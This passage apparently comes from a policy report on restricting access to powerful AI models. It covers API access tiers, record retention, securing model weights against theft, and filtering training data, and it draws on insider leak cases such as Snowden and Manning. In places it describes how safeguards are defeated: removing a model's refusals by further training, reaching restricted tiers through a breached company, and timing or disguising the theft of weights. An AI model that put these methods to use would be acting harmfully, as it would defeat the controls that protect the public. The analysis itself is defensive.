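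Whether to retain records is a harder choice. Investigators at Anthropic could connect the virus research, the military institute and the reseller only because they could examine records from several accounts. But the distillation cases show how much such records reveal. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic received surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, login details for a Russian government database and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. None of those customers had chosen to deal with Anthropic, and anyone who broke into the logs would have found all of this data in one place.

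A developer can reduce this risk by keeping metadata, such as payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests, for much longer than content. It could use the metadata to find resellers and distillers, as Anthropic did when it attributed the February campaigns largely through metadata. It could delete the content early unless a monitor had flagged it. Metadata would be less useful in biology, where the danger lies in what the scientist asks. Wybitul recommends systems that study usage without exposing individual conversations, which would help with audits but not with deciding whether one user is dangerous.

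Automatic checks can also continue when a customer's data isn't stored. OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. Without stored data, though, investigators may have little evidence if they learn of an attack weeks later.

### A casual misuser, a criminal group and a state

API tiers work well against someone with one account and no special skill. Most people who hit a block won't build a network of false identities. They may turn to an open-weight model instead, but its capabilities will lag behind those of the restricted one. The main danger is that a skilled person publishes a way around the safeguards that anyone can copy, so developers have to block such methods quickly.

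Against a criminal group, tiers protect restricted abilities much better than ordinary ones. The suspected ShinyHunters members easily got access to general models, and one of their break-ins took only hours from first entry to mass theft of data. Across the cyberattacks in its September report, Anthropic found attackers using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but never Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June and were offline for part of the period, and Anthropic can report only what it detected. Criminals would most likely reach the upper tiers through an approved company they had already broken into. Limiting access to approved network addresses wouldn't stop them if they worked from that company's own computers.

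A state can keep trying after many refusals. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking spying operation that used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and links it to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard. The operation's agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A state can also set up a real company with valid certificates, recruit an approved employee, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Tiers may keep a developer's newest capabilities from a state for some months, and they force it to use intermediaries that investigators can sometimes trace, but a developer should not assume they will do more.

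## Enforcing tiers on model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model offline without an account, because the login, classifiers and logs stay on the developer's computers. The thief can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of experiments in which attackers undid a model's protections within several hundred training steps or fewer. Copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer may never learn of the theft.

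Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. The US research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

### LLaMA's approved researchers

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it had approved, but the restriction soon failed. In early March 2023, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the files spread through torrents, in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta later got the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a script that downloaded the weights, but it couldn't delete the copies on people's machines.

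US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked Meta in June how it had assessed the risk that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud and malware. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, criticizes the company's vetting and safeguards, which "appear to have been minimal".

Better vetting would have helped less than the senators implied. Suppose Meta had approved *N* researchers, each with an independent chance *q* of leaking the file. Then:

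chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If 1,000 researchers hold the weights and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that at least one leaks them is 63 per cent. To cut that to 5 per cent, Meta would have needed a leak rate of about one in 20,000 researchers, and no check on documents or employers can select people that precisely. A single dishonest holder of the weights ends the restriction for everyone, whereas a dishonest user of a hosted model exposes only one account, which the developer can close.

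A developer can hide a mark in each copy of a model's weights to identify whoever leaks it. The French company Mistral did this with an early model, and in January 2024 its chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a marked copy. The mark may deter the next customer from leaking, but it didn't let Mistral retrieve the leaked copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists in security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

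| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
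| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups | Sealed processors, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartments |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a strong attacker will get through some of them. A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, since even the best firewall won't stop a bribed engineer from leaking the weights.

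The upper levels are informed guesses about what would work. The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Where the developers stand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it protects the weights of its stronger models against most criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. That corresponds roughly to SL3, except that the company excludes "sophisticated insiders" as well as state programmes that specifically target it. It defines these insiders, regardless of skill, as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so the exclusion covers the employees who could most easily take a copy.

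*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, says Anthropic admits that it can't stop the most capable state attackers and believes no other leading developer can either. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights but has blacked out caveats to six of them. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it makes customer checks stricter and distillation harder, so access tiers make the weights more valuable to the people they exclude.

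Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to finish most of a long list of further improvements by July 2027.

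OpenAI has disclosed less. When it tightened controls on Astra in August, it mentioned "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" but didn't say which attackers these would stop. In September, OpenAI said it had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to strengthen its isolation and network controls. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but these recommendations don't show which protections the company has built.

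Outside reviewers have been more critical. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to industry insiders and compared the leading laboratories' security to Swiss cheese. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent commentary, argues that companies have powerful incentives to leave things as they are and that there is no sign the government will make them act. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that store them, so a developer must also worry about spies working for its suppliers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though the practice was declining.

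None of these is a full audit, and the Gladstone report predates Anthropic's 2026 work. But Anthropic and its critics agree that the main weakness is too little protection of the strongest models' weights against a determined state, which has the computers to run them.

### Few readers, two approvals, sealed processors

Most staff who work on a model don't need to read its weights. They can send it prompts or start a training run through software that doesn't expose the file. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that a developer can't secure weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limiting staff access still leaves a weak point, because every machine that answers customers has to load the weights. An intruder who takes over one of these machines doesn't need to be among the people granted access.

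Arnold wants the government to vet and clear staff who work on high-risk models, and to treat the models as state secrets. Clearances suit these staff much better than they suit customers. At the government's current price of $6,240 each, Top Secret investigations for 50 people would cost $312,000. An eight-month wait also matters less for a permanent employee, who can do other work in the meantime, than for a defender who needs a model this week.

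Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to weights, so a thief would have to deceive or recruit two people. The second person may, however, approve requests out of habit. Anthropic has seen this with a similar check, in which employees review commands before its coding agent runs them. It found these reviews weak at catching harmful commands, even when the disguise was simple, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. Approvals for weights should work better if requests are rare and the reviewer has to know the reason for each one.

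Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, limits what even an administrator can see:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them.
2. A processor sends a signed statement of what it is and which software it has loaded.
3. A separate server checks the statement and, if it matches an approved list, releases the key.
4. The processor decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine can't read.

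A cloud company could then run a model without its staff being able to copy it. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use with large models. The protection fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder send the weights out, or if someone with authority over the list approves malicious software. Sealed chips can also leak information physically. Arnold describes an attack in which hackers worked out the design of a small model from its hardware's power consumption alone, though recovering a trillion weights would be far harder.

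### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights because the file is so large. If a model has *P* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the network allows *r* bytes out per second, copying it takes *P* × *b* / *r* seconds. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a terabyte. A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can round each parameter to half a byte, which halves the time.

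| Cap on outgoing data | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

At the lowest cap, the theft would take about three months, which is most of the shortest lead AISI has measured of closed models over open-weight ones. The cap only delays the theft so that the security team has time to notice it, and 28 hours may not be enough if the copying starts on a Saturday.

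A slow link can still carry customers' answers because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a link of 1 megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A large service would need thousands of such links. A thief who controlled 1,000 of them could send a different piece of the file through each and finish in just over two hours instead of 93 days. The developer therefore has to cap total traffic as well as the traffic on each link, and raise the total cap as its business grows. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

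A thief could also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that might detect this by checking whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. But a network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk, and a drive smaller than a phone can hold a terabyte. Developers also move weights between data centres, so some fast connections have to exist.

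Complete isolation would remove the network route. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they would slow its staff. It planned to run some models in isolation soon.

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the ideas used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation. But a thief who has only the ideas still needs the data and computers to train a model, so the weights deserve stricter protection.

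### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also control what a model learns before anyone can copy its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched for terms from a blocklist that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to go to the second stage, in which a small classifier selected which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

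The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The public version of this test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

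The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Circuit breaking, a leading suppression method, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The protection quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could remove the protection by accident.

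This is the best evidence so far that a restriction can survive in weights that anyone may alter, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A criminal group could afford to spend a hundred times as much, and a state could train on everything the filter had removed.

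Supplying the missing documents is easier still. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right papers could also read them without a model. This is somewhat reassuring for a simple question, but less so for a task that requires combining 50 papers.

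In later work, the GRAM models, which keep knowledge of sensitive fields in separate modules, also resisted a small amount of retraining after a module was removed. A developer could therefore train one model and delete the virology module from the files it publishes. But nobody has shown that a well-funded attempt couldn't restore the missing knowledge, or that a capable model couldn't regain it by reading.

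Filtering is also better at removing facts than skills. Leaving virology papers out of the training data deprives a model of particular details about viruses. But a model trained without attack code can still program, and a good programmer can often work out how to exploit a flaw from a description of it. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove much of what customers pay for.

### The open-weight releases of late 2026

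The largest models that anyone can download are now far bigger than the ones in these experiments. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, and The Next Web (2026) gives its size as a trillion parameters, about 145 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from The Rundown AI (2026), reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

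Because the developers of these models compete on programming ability, they are unlikely to filter out the skills that matter most in cybersecurity. Filtering is more promising for biology, since few buyers of a coding model need it to know virology. But one developer's filtering doesn't affect another's models. If Amazon removed virology from Ergo and Moonshot left it in Kimi, someone planning to misuse it would download Kimi. The developer of the most capable open-weight model has the most reason to filter, because its release gives the public new capabilities.

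After a large model is released, one point of control remains: the cloud companies that rent out servers to run it. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 needs about a terabyte of memory, which is barely within the capacity of eight H200 chips. Few people own such a server, so most users will rent one. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more useful against them. But eight chips cost only $32 an hour at the same assumed price, and a cloud company that doesn't inspect its customers' work won't know which model they are running.

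### Tiers by host and by content

A developer that shares a model's weights can't enforce a system like Anthropic's, in which one user is allowed to analyse malware and another to write it, because anyone who holds the weights can do both. The developer can still choose who receives the weights and what they contain.

| Who may hold the files | What the files could safely include | Main weakness |
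|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Every ability | Insiders and state hackers |
| A few audited cloud companies | Every ability, with sealed processors and capped traffic | The least careful host |
| A government's classified network | The abilities its agencies need | The developer may not see misuse |
| Approved customers, on their own machines | Only what the developer would be willing to publish | One leak gives the files to everyone |
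| Anyone | Only what remains after filtering | Retraining, and documents supplied by the user |

The number of holders explains most of the difference between the second row and the fourth. If each of five hosts has a 1 per cent chance of losing the files in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. With 200 equally secure customers, it is 87 per cent. The shelved US export control on weights also concerned who received the files, but a licence for one careful recipient is little guide to the risk from the two-hundredth.

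Anthropic already uses the third arrangement. It offers Claude Gov, a version trained to refuse fewer national security requests, in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an accredited network. In its February report, Anthropic said it didn't monitor how these users used the model. It relied on the government's vetting, guarded rooms and criminal penalties, safeguards that few private customers could match.

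O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine a filtered model with access tiers. A developer could train a hosted model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate library, and let the model retrieve from it only for trusted users. The developer could then grant or withdraw access to the knowledge one user at a time. This relies on the model's ability to use documents, which weakens filtering in a downloadable model. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company could run the filtered weights on its own machines, and its virologists could apply for access to the hosted library.

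## Leaks by people who held clearances

Anthropic relies on government vetting, guarded rooms and criminal penalties to restrain the users of Claude Gov, its model for classified networks. The same safeguards applied to Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira, who all held Top Secret clearances. Between 2010 and 2023, each carried out one of the largest known leaks of US secrets.

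### Reading whatever the network held

Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq whose job included downloading reports of attacks and plotting them on maps. Her account on the military's Secret network also gave her access to files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and State Department cables from around the world. According to an Army appeals court in *United States v. Manning*, she copied such files onto CDs in a secure facility, took the discs to her quarters and sent the contents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. One was a cable about a dispute between Britain, the Netherlands and Iceland, which she almost certainly didn't need for her work on attacks in Iraq.

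In March 2010 Chelsea Manning installed Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, and copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Nobody questioned the discs she used, because by her account her colleagues carried music and films in and out the same way. She had signed two nondisclosure agreements and had made a slide show warning against posting secrets online. Investigators caught her in May 2010 after she confessed in an online chat to Adrian Lamo, a hacker, who reported her.

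The court held that Chelsea Manning had exceeded her authorized access by using Wget to bypass the State Department's portal. The judges wrote that the case would have raised a different issue if she had clicked through the portal for each file. An AI developer that wants legal backing for its rules should therefore state what members may use the model for and how they may use it, including any limits on automation and volume.

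Teixeira was a computer specialist at an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. He needed an account on a Top Secret network to keep it running, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that some staff thought a clearance and a login entitled them to look at anything they could find. Managers had added to the confusion by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would see why their work mattered.

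From February 2022, Teixeira posted secrets on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. At first he retyped text, then he took documents home and photographed them. On some night shifts his crew of three were the only people in the building, and no software monitored what they printed.

The Inspector General considers it insufficient to let whoever holds a secret decide who needs to know it, because so much classified information is now digital and people can search a network without asking anyone. Users of a hosted AI model can also get information without asking anyone, so the developer has to check their requests against a declared scope.

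### Administrators with the run of the system

Snowden worked for the contractor Dell as a systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016) says he removed more than 1.5 million documents. He began mass downloads in July 2012 with Wget, a download tool already on the network for administrators. Later he used his privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several of them to give him their login credentials.

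Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his copying triggered no alerts. Another administrator noticed that he was using far more storage than most people, but accepted his explanation that it was for work. In 2013 Snowden moved to an analyst's job in a different building, where the computers didn't let him copy files out, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to copy them there.

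The committee's review is hostile to Snowden. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* calls its summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact. The committee says in that summary that he never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but mentions in a footnote that an associate claimed to have seen records of one. The review's account of the security failures is more reliable because it draws largely on the NSA's records, and the agency had no reason to make itself look careless.

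According to the committee, three fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it:

- automatic detection of malicious bulk downloading with tools such as Wget
- disabling disc drives and USB ports for staff who didn't need them
- requiring two people for any transfer to removable media

Manning had used the same program, along with discs, more than two years before Snowden began. Reform was slow after both leaks. Homeland Security Today reported that a GAO audit found the Defense Department had a mixed record on making the changes President Obama ordered after Manning's disclosures. The NSA drew up a list of fixes after Snowden's disclosures, but many were unfinished a year later, and four were still unfinished in August 2016.

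In April of that year, Schulte stole hacking tools from the CIA unit where he had helped write them. Prosecutors said managers had caught him restoring privileges they had revoked, and had then removed administrator rights from all the developers. But he had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. He used it to copy the backups, then deleted log files to hide what he had done. When an AI developer revokes a user's access to a model, it should end every open session and running agent as well as block new logins.

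The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the unit hadn't put most of its sensitive tools in compartments. Users shared administrator passwords, and the network had no activity monitoring or effective controls on removable media. The agency learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. If a foreign state had taken them and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

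ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports that Schulte's lawyers used these weaknesses in his defence, arguing that hundreds of people might have had access to the same information. A jury nevertheless convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes. A company whose staff share one AI account, as the CIA's staff shared passwords, would likely face a similar dispute. Individual logins help identify who was responsible and protect the rest of the team from suspicion.

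The network had met all of the CIA's requirements at the time. Access programmes that accept a customer's word that it complies with a list of controls face the same risk, because the list may leave out important controls. The task force recommended separating the tools and the people who work on them, and strictly enforcing need-to-know for zero-day exploits.

### Warnings that went no further

In the summer of 2022, colleagues saw Teixeira reading intelligence he didn't need. In September a member of his unit saw him copying some of it onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he shredded it. In October he showed suspiciously detailed knowledge at a briefing, and in January 2023 another colleague found him reading intelligence again.

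His superiors twice ordered him to stop and wrote memos about three of the incidents. But security officials were not told until after the fourth incident, and then they received only a heavily watered-down account. The Inspector General concluded that three people knew they had to report him and deliberately didn't, because they feared security officials might "overreact". A full report would probably have ended the leak several months earlier.

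Jack Teixeira's supervisors didn't know he was posting secrets, according to *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, from CBS News. They may have thought they were protecting a nosy young airman's career. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024.

A developer can make reporting easier by keeping the first consequence small. If an employer reports that an approved user is exploring systems outside her assignment, the developer could pause her access to exploit development for a day while someone asks her about it. Colleagues are more likely to speak up if the report leads to a short pause than if it could end her career.

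Background investigators had also found negative information about Teixeira. Officials judged that it didn't rule out a clearance, and they didn't pass the details to his unit. At an AI company, reviewers who approve an applicant despite doubts should share those doubts with the monitoring team, so that the team doesn't mistake later odd behavior for the first warning sign.

Snowden's record shows the same problem between agencies. In spring 2009 the NSA checked a shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved his access. About three weeks later, an entry that would count against him appeared in the database, but the NSA received no alert. When Snowden needed access to CIA systems in 2010, the CIA saw the entry and refused. He still went on to the NSA in Hawaii. His routine reinvestigation in 2011 hadn't helped, because the investigators never spoke to his former CIA supervisors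 and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. If AI developers ever share records on approved companies, they will need automatic alerts when a record changes.

Manning's case is harder to learn from. A supervisor regarded her mental state as a constant concern, but urged psychiatrists to give her more treatment so that she could keep working (Global News, *Manning's mental instability ideally would have blocked deployment but Army needed skills*). The Army left her clearance in place until her arrest (Los Angeles Times, *Manning’s supervisor describes brawl, suspicions he was a spy*, 2013). Her lawyers argued that she would never have leaked anything if the Army had acted sooner (The Washington Times, 2013).

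Distress is a poor guide to who will leak. Far more people are distressed than betray secrets, and taking away their clearances would teach others to hide their distress. Officials told CBS News that an internal Army inquiry found gross negligence in Manning's supervision but didn't fault the original decision to clear her. Supervisors could have controlled the discs she copied files onto without judging her mental state.

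### The anthrax case

Psychiatric history matters more for people who handle pathogens. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters of 2001, had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than two decades and examined powder from one of the letters for the investigators. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

Genetic tests linked the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Ivins kept, though other people also had access to it. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found the tests consistent with the flask being the source, but said the link was less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. Science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings.

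After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts examined his medical records with a court's permission. It concluded that his history should have kept him away from anthrax and that the Army could have discovered it by following up. The panel accepted the FBI's view that he was guilty, which may have biased its reading of the records. But its finding that the Army missed his history holds even if someone else sent the letters.

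The government has since added the FBI's records check. Since 2012, it has also required laboratories to assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and to keep monitoring them for problems. An AI company has no similar right to a customer's medical history and shouldn't seek one. In biology, it can limit access to users whose laboratories already make these assessments, and it can require a second scientist to approve the most sensitive work.

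### Professionals who turned their skills to crime

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million. The thefts cost his employer $35 million. His lawyer said the tools weren't classified.

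Williams is the closest match to an approved user of a cyber model. A developer checking Trenchant would have found a real company with skilled staff, government customers and an isolated network. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* says Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's data and logs. He copied the tools onto a portable device.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company started an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates. Colleagues told the subordinate he was suspected of stealing Chrome exploits, but he said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. In June 2025 Williams signed a contract for another sale, worth $500,000. In July he explained to FBI agents how an insider might have taken the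 code, and in August they confronted him with his contracts and payment records.

A developer that notices something odd in a customer's use of a model will naturally ask the head of the approved team, who at Trenchant would have been the thief. Developers should require each customer to name a second contact outside the team, such as the company's general counsel, and avoid telling either contact which records looked suspicious.

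An approved user might be able to make exploits to sell rather than steal them from an employer. In 2023 the Russian broker advertised prices of $200,000 to $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours to develop a working browser attack in OpenAI's tests, so someone with the right access could produce a comparable tool to sell within days. Many researchers legitimately look for such flaws, and the developer's logs wouldn't show the sale. The developer could compare the new flaws in its logs with those the customer reports to software makers, and ask about any still unreported after a few months. This wouldn't work for companies like Trenchant, which legally sell exploits to governments and keep them secret on purpose.

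Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at a security company, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 they and a third man from the industry carried out ransomware attacks. They used software from the criminal group BlackCat, which took a share of the proceeds, and extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. Both men pleaded guilty in December 2025.

Anthropic's Defense Access permits incident response work, and both men had the kind of job that supports an application. Limiting which of their employers' files they could read wouldn't have prevented the attacks, because they misused their skills. A check on targets would have been more likely to stop them, since their victims hadn't agreed to a test.

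### Motive and timing

The US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center has studied 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. Money was a common motive throughout, but loyalty to another country became more prominent after the Cold War. Resentment of an employer, a wish for recognition and personal crises also recur, often together. Most of the spies volunteered rather than being recruited.

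Williams fits this pattern because he approached the Russian broker himself, using a false name. He earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so a high salary does little to prevent greed. Manning and Snowden said they wanted to inform the public, and many people regard them as whistleblowers. Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on colleagues. Screening for debts would probably have missed most of these people, but limits on bulk copying would have obstructed all of them, whatever their reasons.

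Few of the spies in such studies seem to have taken their jobs to spy. They typically passed their first vetting and changed later, which is the main argument for continuous vetting. Ivins and Williams had both held their jobs for years before the crimes. But the young leakers acted soon after an official check. Teixeira began posting about eight months after officials approved his clearance, and Snowden began his mass downloads 14 months after his reinvestigation. An annual review of an AI company's approved users would catch some changes in their circumstances, but monitoring how they use the model is more likely to catch a problem in time.

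### How long the thefts went unnoticed

| Person | First known theft or leak | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | By January 2010 | An online acquaintance reported her | At least 4 months |
| Snowden | July 2012 | Journalists published the documents | Almost 11 months |
| Schulte | April 2016 | WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools | Almost 11 months |
| Teixeira | February 2022 | Documents spread from Discord to the press | About 14 months |
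| Williams | April 2022 | The FBI learned that a foreign broker had the code | About 30 months |

The organizations' own monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of these cases. If an access programme took as long to notice an abuse as most of these organizations did, open-weight models would probably have matched the restricted capabilities before anyone acted.

Hosted models have a large advantage here because the developer holds the logs. A customer's administrator can't delete them, as Schulte did, or decide what internal investigators can see, as Williams could. That advantage shrinks if the developer agrees not to retain the customer's data, and it doesn't apply to the developer's own staff, who may be able to alter the logs or copy the weights.

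| Recurring failure | Cases | Matching control in an AI programme | What the control would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the job | Manning, Teixeira, Snowden | Access for named projects, with requests checked against a declared scope | Misuse of results from permitted work |
| Trusted administrators | Snowden, Schulte, Williams | A second person to approve new permissions, and revocation that closes open sessions | Two people working together |
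| Warnings not passed on | Teixeira, Snowden, Ivins | A reporting line to the developer, a contact outside the team, and a short pause as the first response | Problems that no colleague notices |
| Activity that nobody recorded or reviewed | Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira | Automatic alerts on unusual volume, hours or targets, with a named reviewer | Slow misuse that resembles the job |
| Easy copying | Manning, Snowden, Schulte, Williams | Weights kept on the developer's computers, with query limits for users | Answers that users have already saved |

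The alerts need particular care with security professionals, because Snowden's transfers looked normal for a job that involved moving files, and a penetration tester's requests will always look like attacks. The developer should compare each user's requests with her declared assignment and with those of colleagues doing similar work, since a threshold set for the general public would flag every tester.

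### Cases against the number of people cleared

The 209 espionage cases average about three a year. If the number of cleared people had always been roughly 3.9 million, as it is now, that would be one case a year for every 1.3 million of them. At the same rate, an AI programme with 10,000 users would have one case about every 130 years.

That figure is unreliable for developers because the researchers could count only known cases, and some of those spies held no clearance. The CIA learned that its tools had been stolen only because the recipient published them, so other thefts may have gone undetected. Access programmes also attract people who want attack tools, and there are ready buyers for what those tools produce. The small group of people who write exploits for Western governments is a better comparison than the whole cleared workforce, and Williams's leak came from that group.

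The ratio also gives every case equal weight, although one person with administrator rights took 1.5 million documents. It does show that known betrayal by cleared people is rare. A developer that treats every approved user as a suspect will therefore mostly harass honest users, and would do better to limit how much damage any one account can cause.

Defenders of the clearance system reply, with some justification, that the public rarely hears about its successes. The same inquiries do record a few. The CIA's refusal in 2010 kept Snowden away from its systems, at least for a time. The CIA task force also judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never obtained the finished versions of the stolen tools. The unit kept these in a folder that was better protected and, because of its size, harder to copy.

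Nobody knows how many potential leakers the questionnaire, the investigation or the threat of prison has deterred. To measure that, a government would have to clear some people without vetting them and see what happened, which none will do. The record of leaks therefore can't show whether clearances are worth their cost, but it is good evidence of which controls were missing when clearances failed.

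A developer can test its own controls much more easily. It could ask a few trusted customers to have an employee secretly break the rules in harmless ways, for example by scanning an undeclared test server, borrowing a colleague's login or running a large job at night. It could then measure how many of these incidents reached a reviewer and how long that took.

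## Breaches of restricted access at AI companies

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave its chosen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Members of a small online group that Anthropic hadn't invited were using the model the same day.

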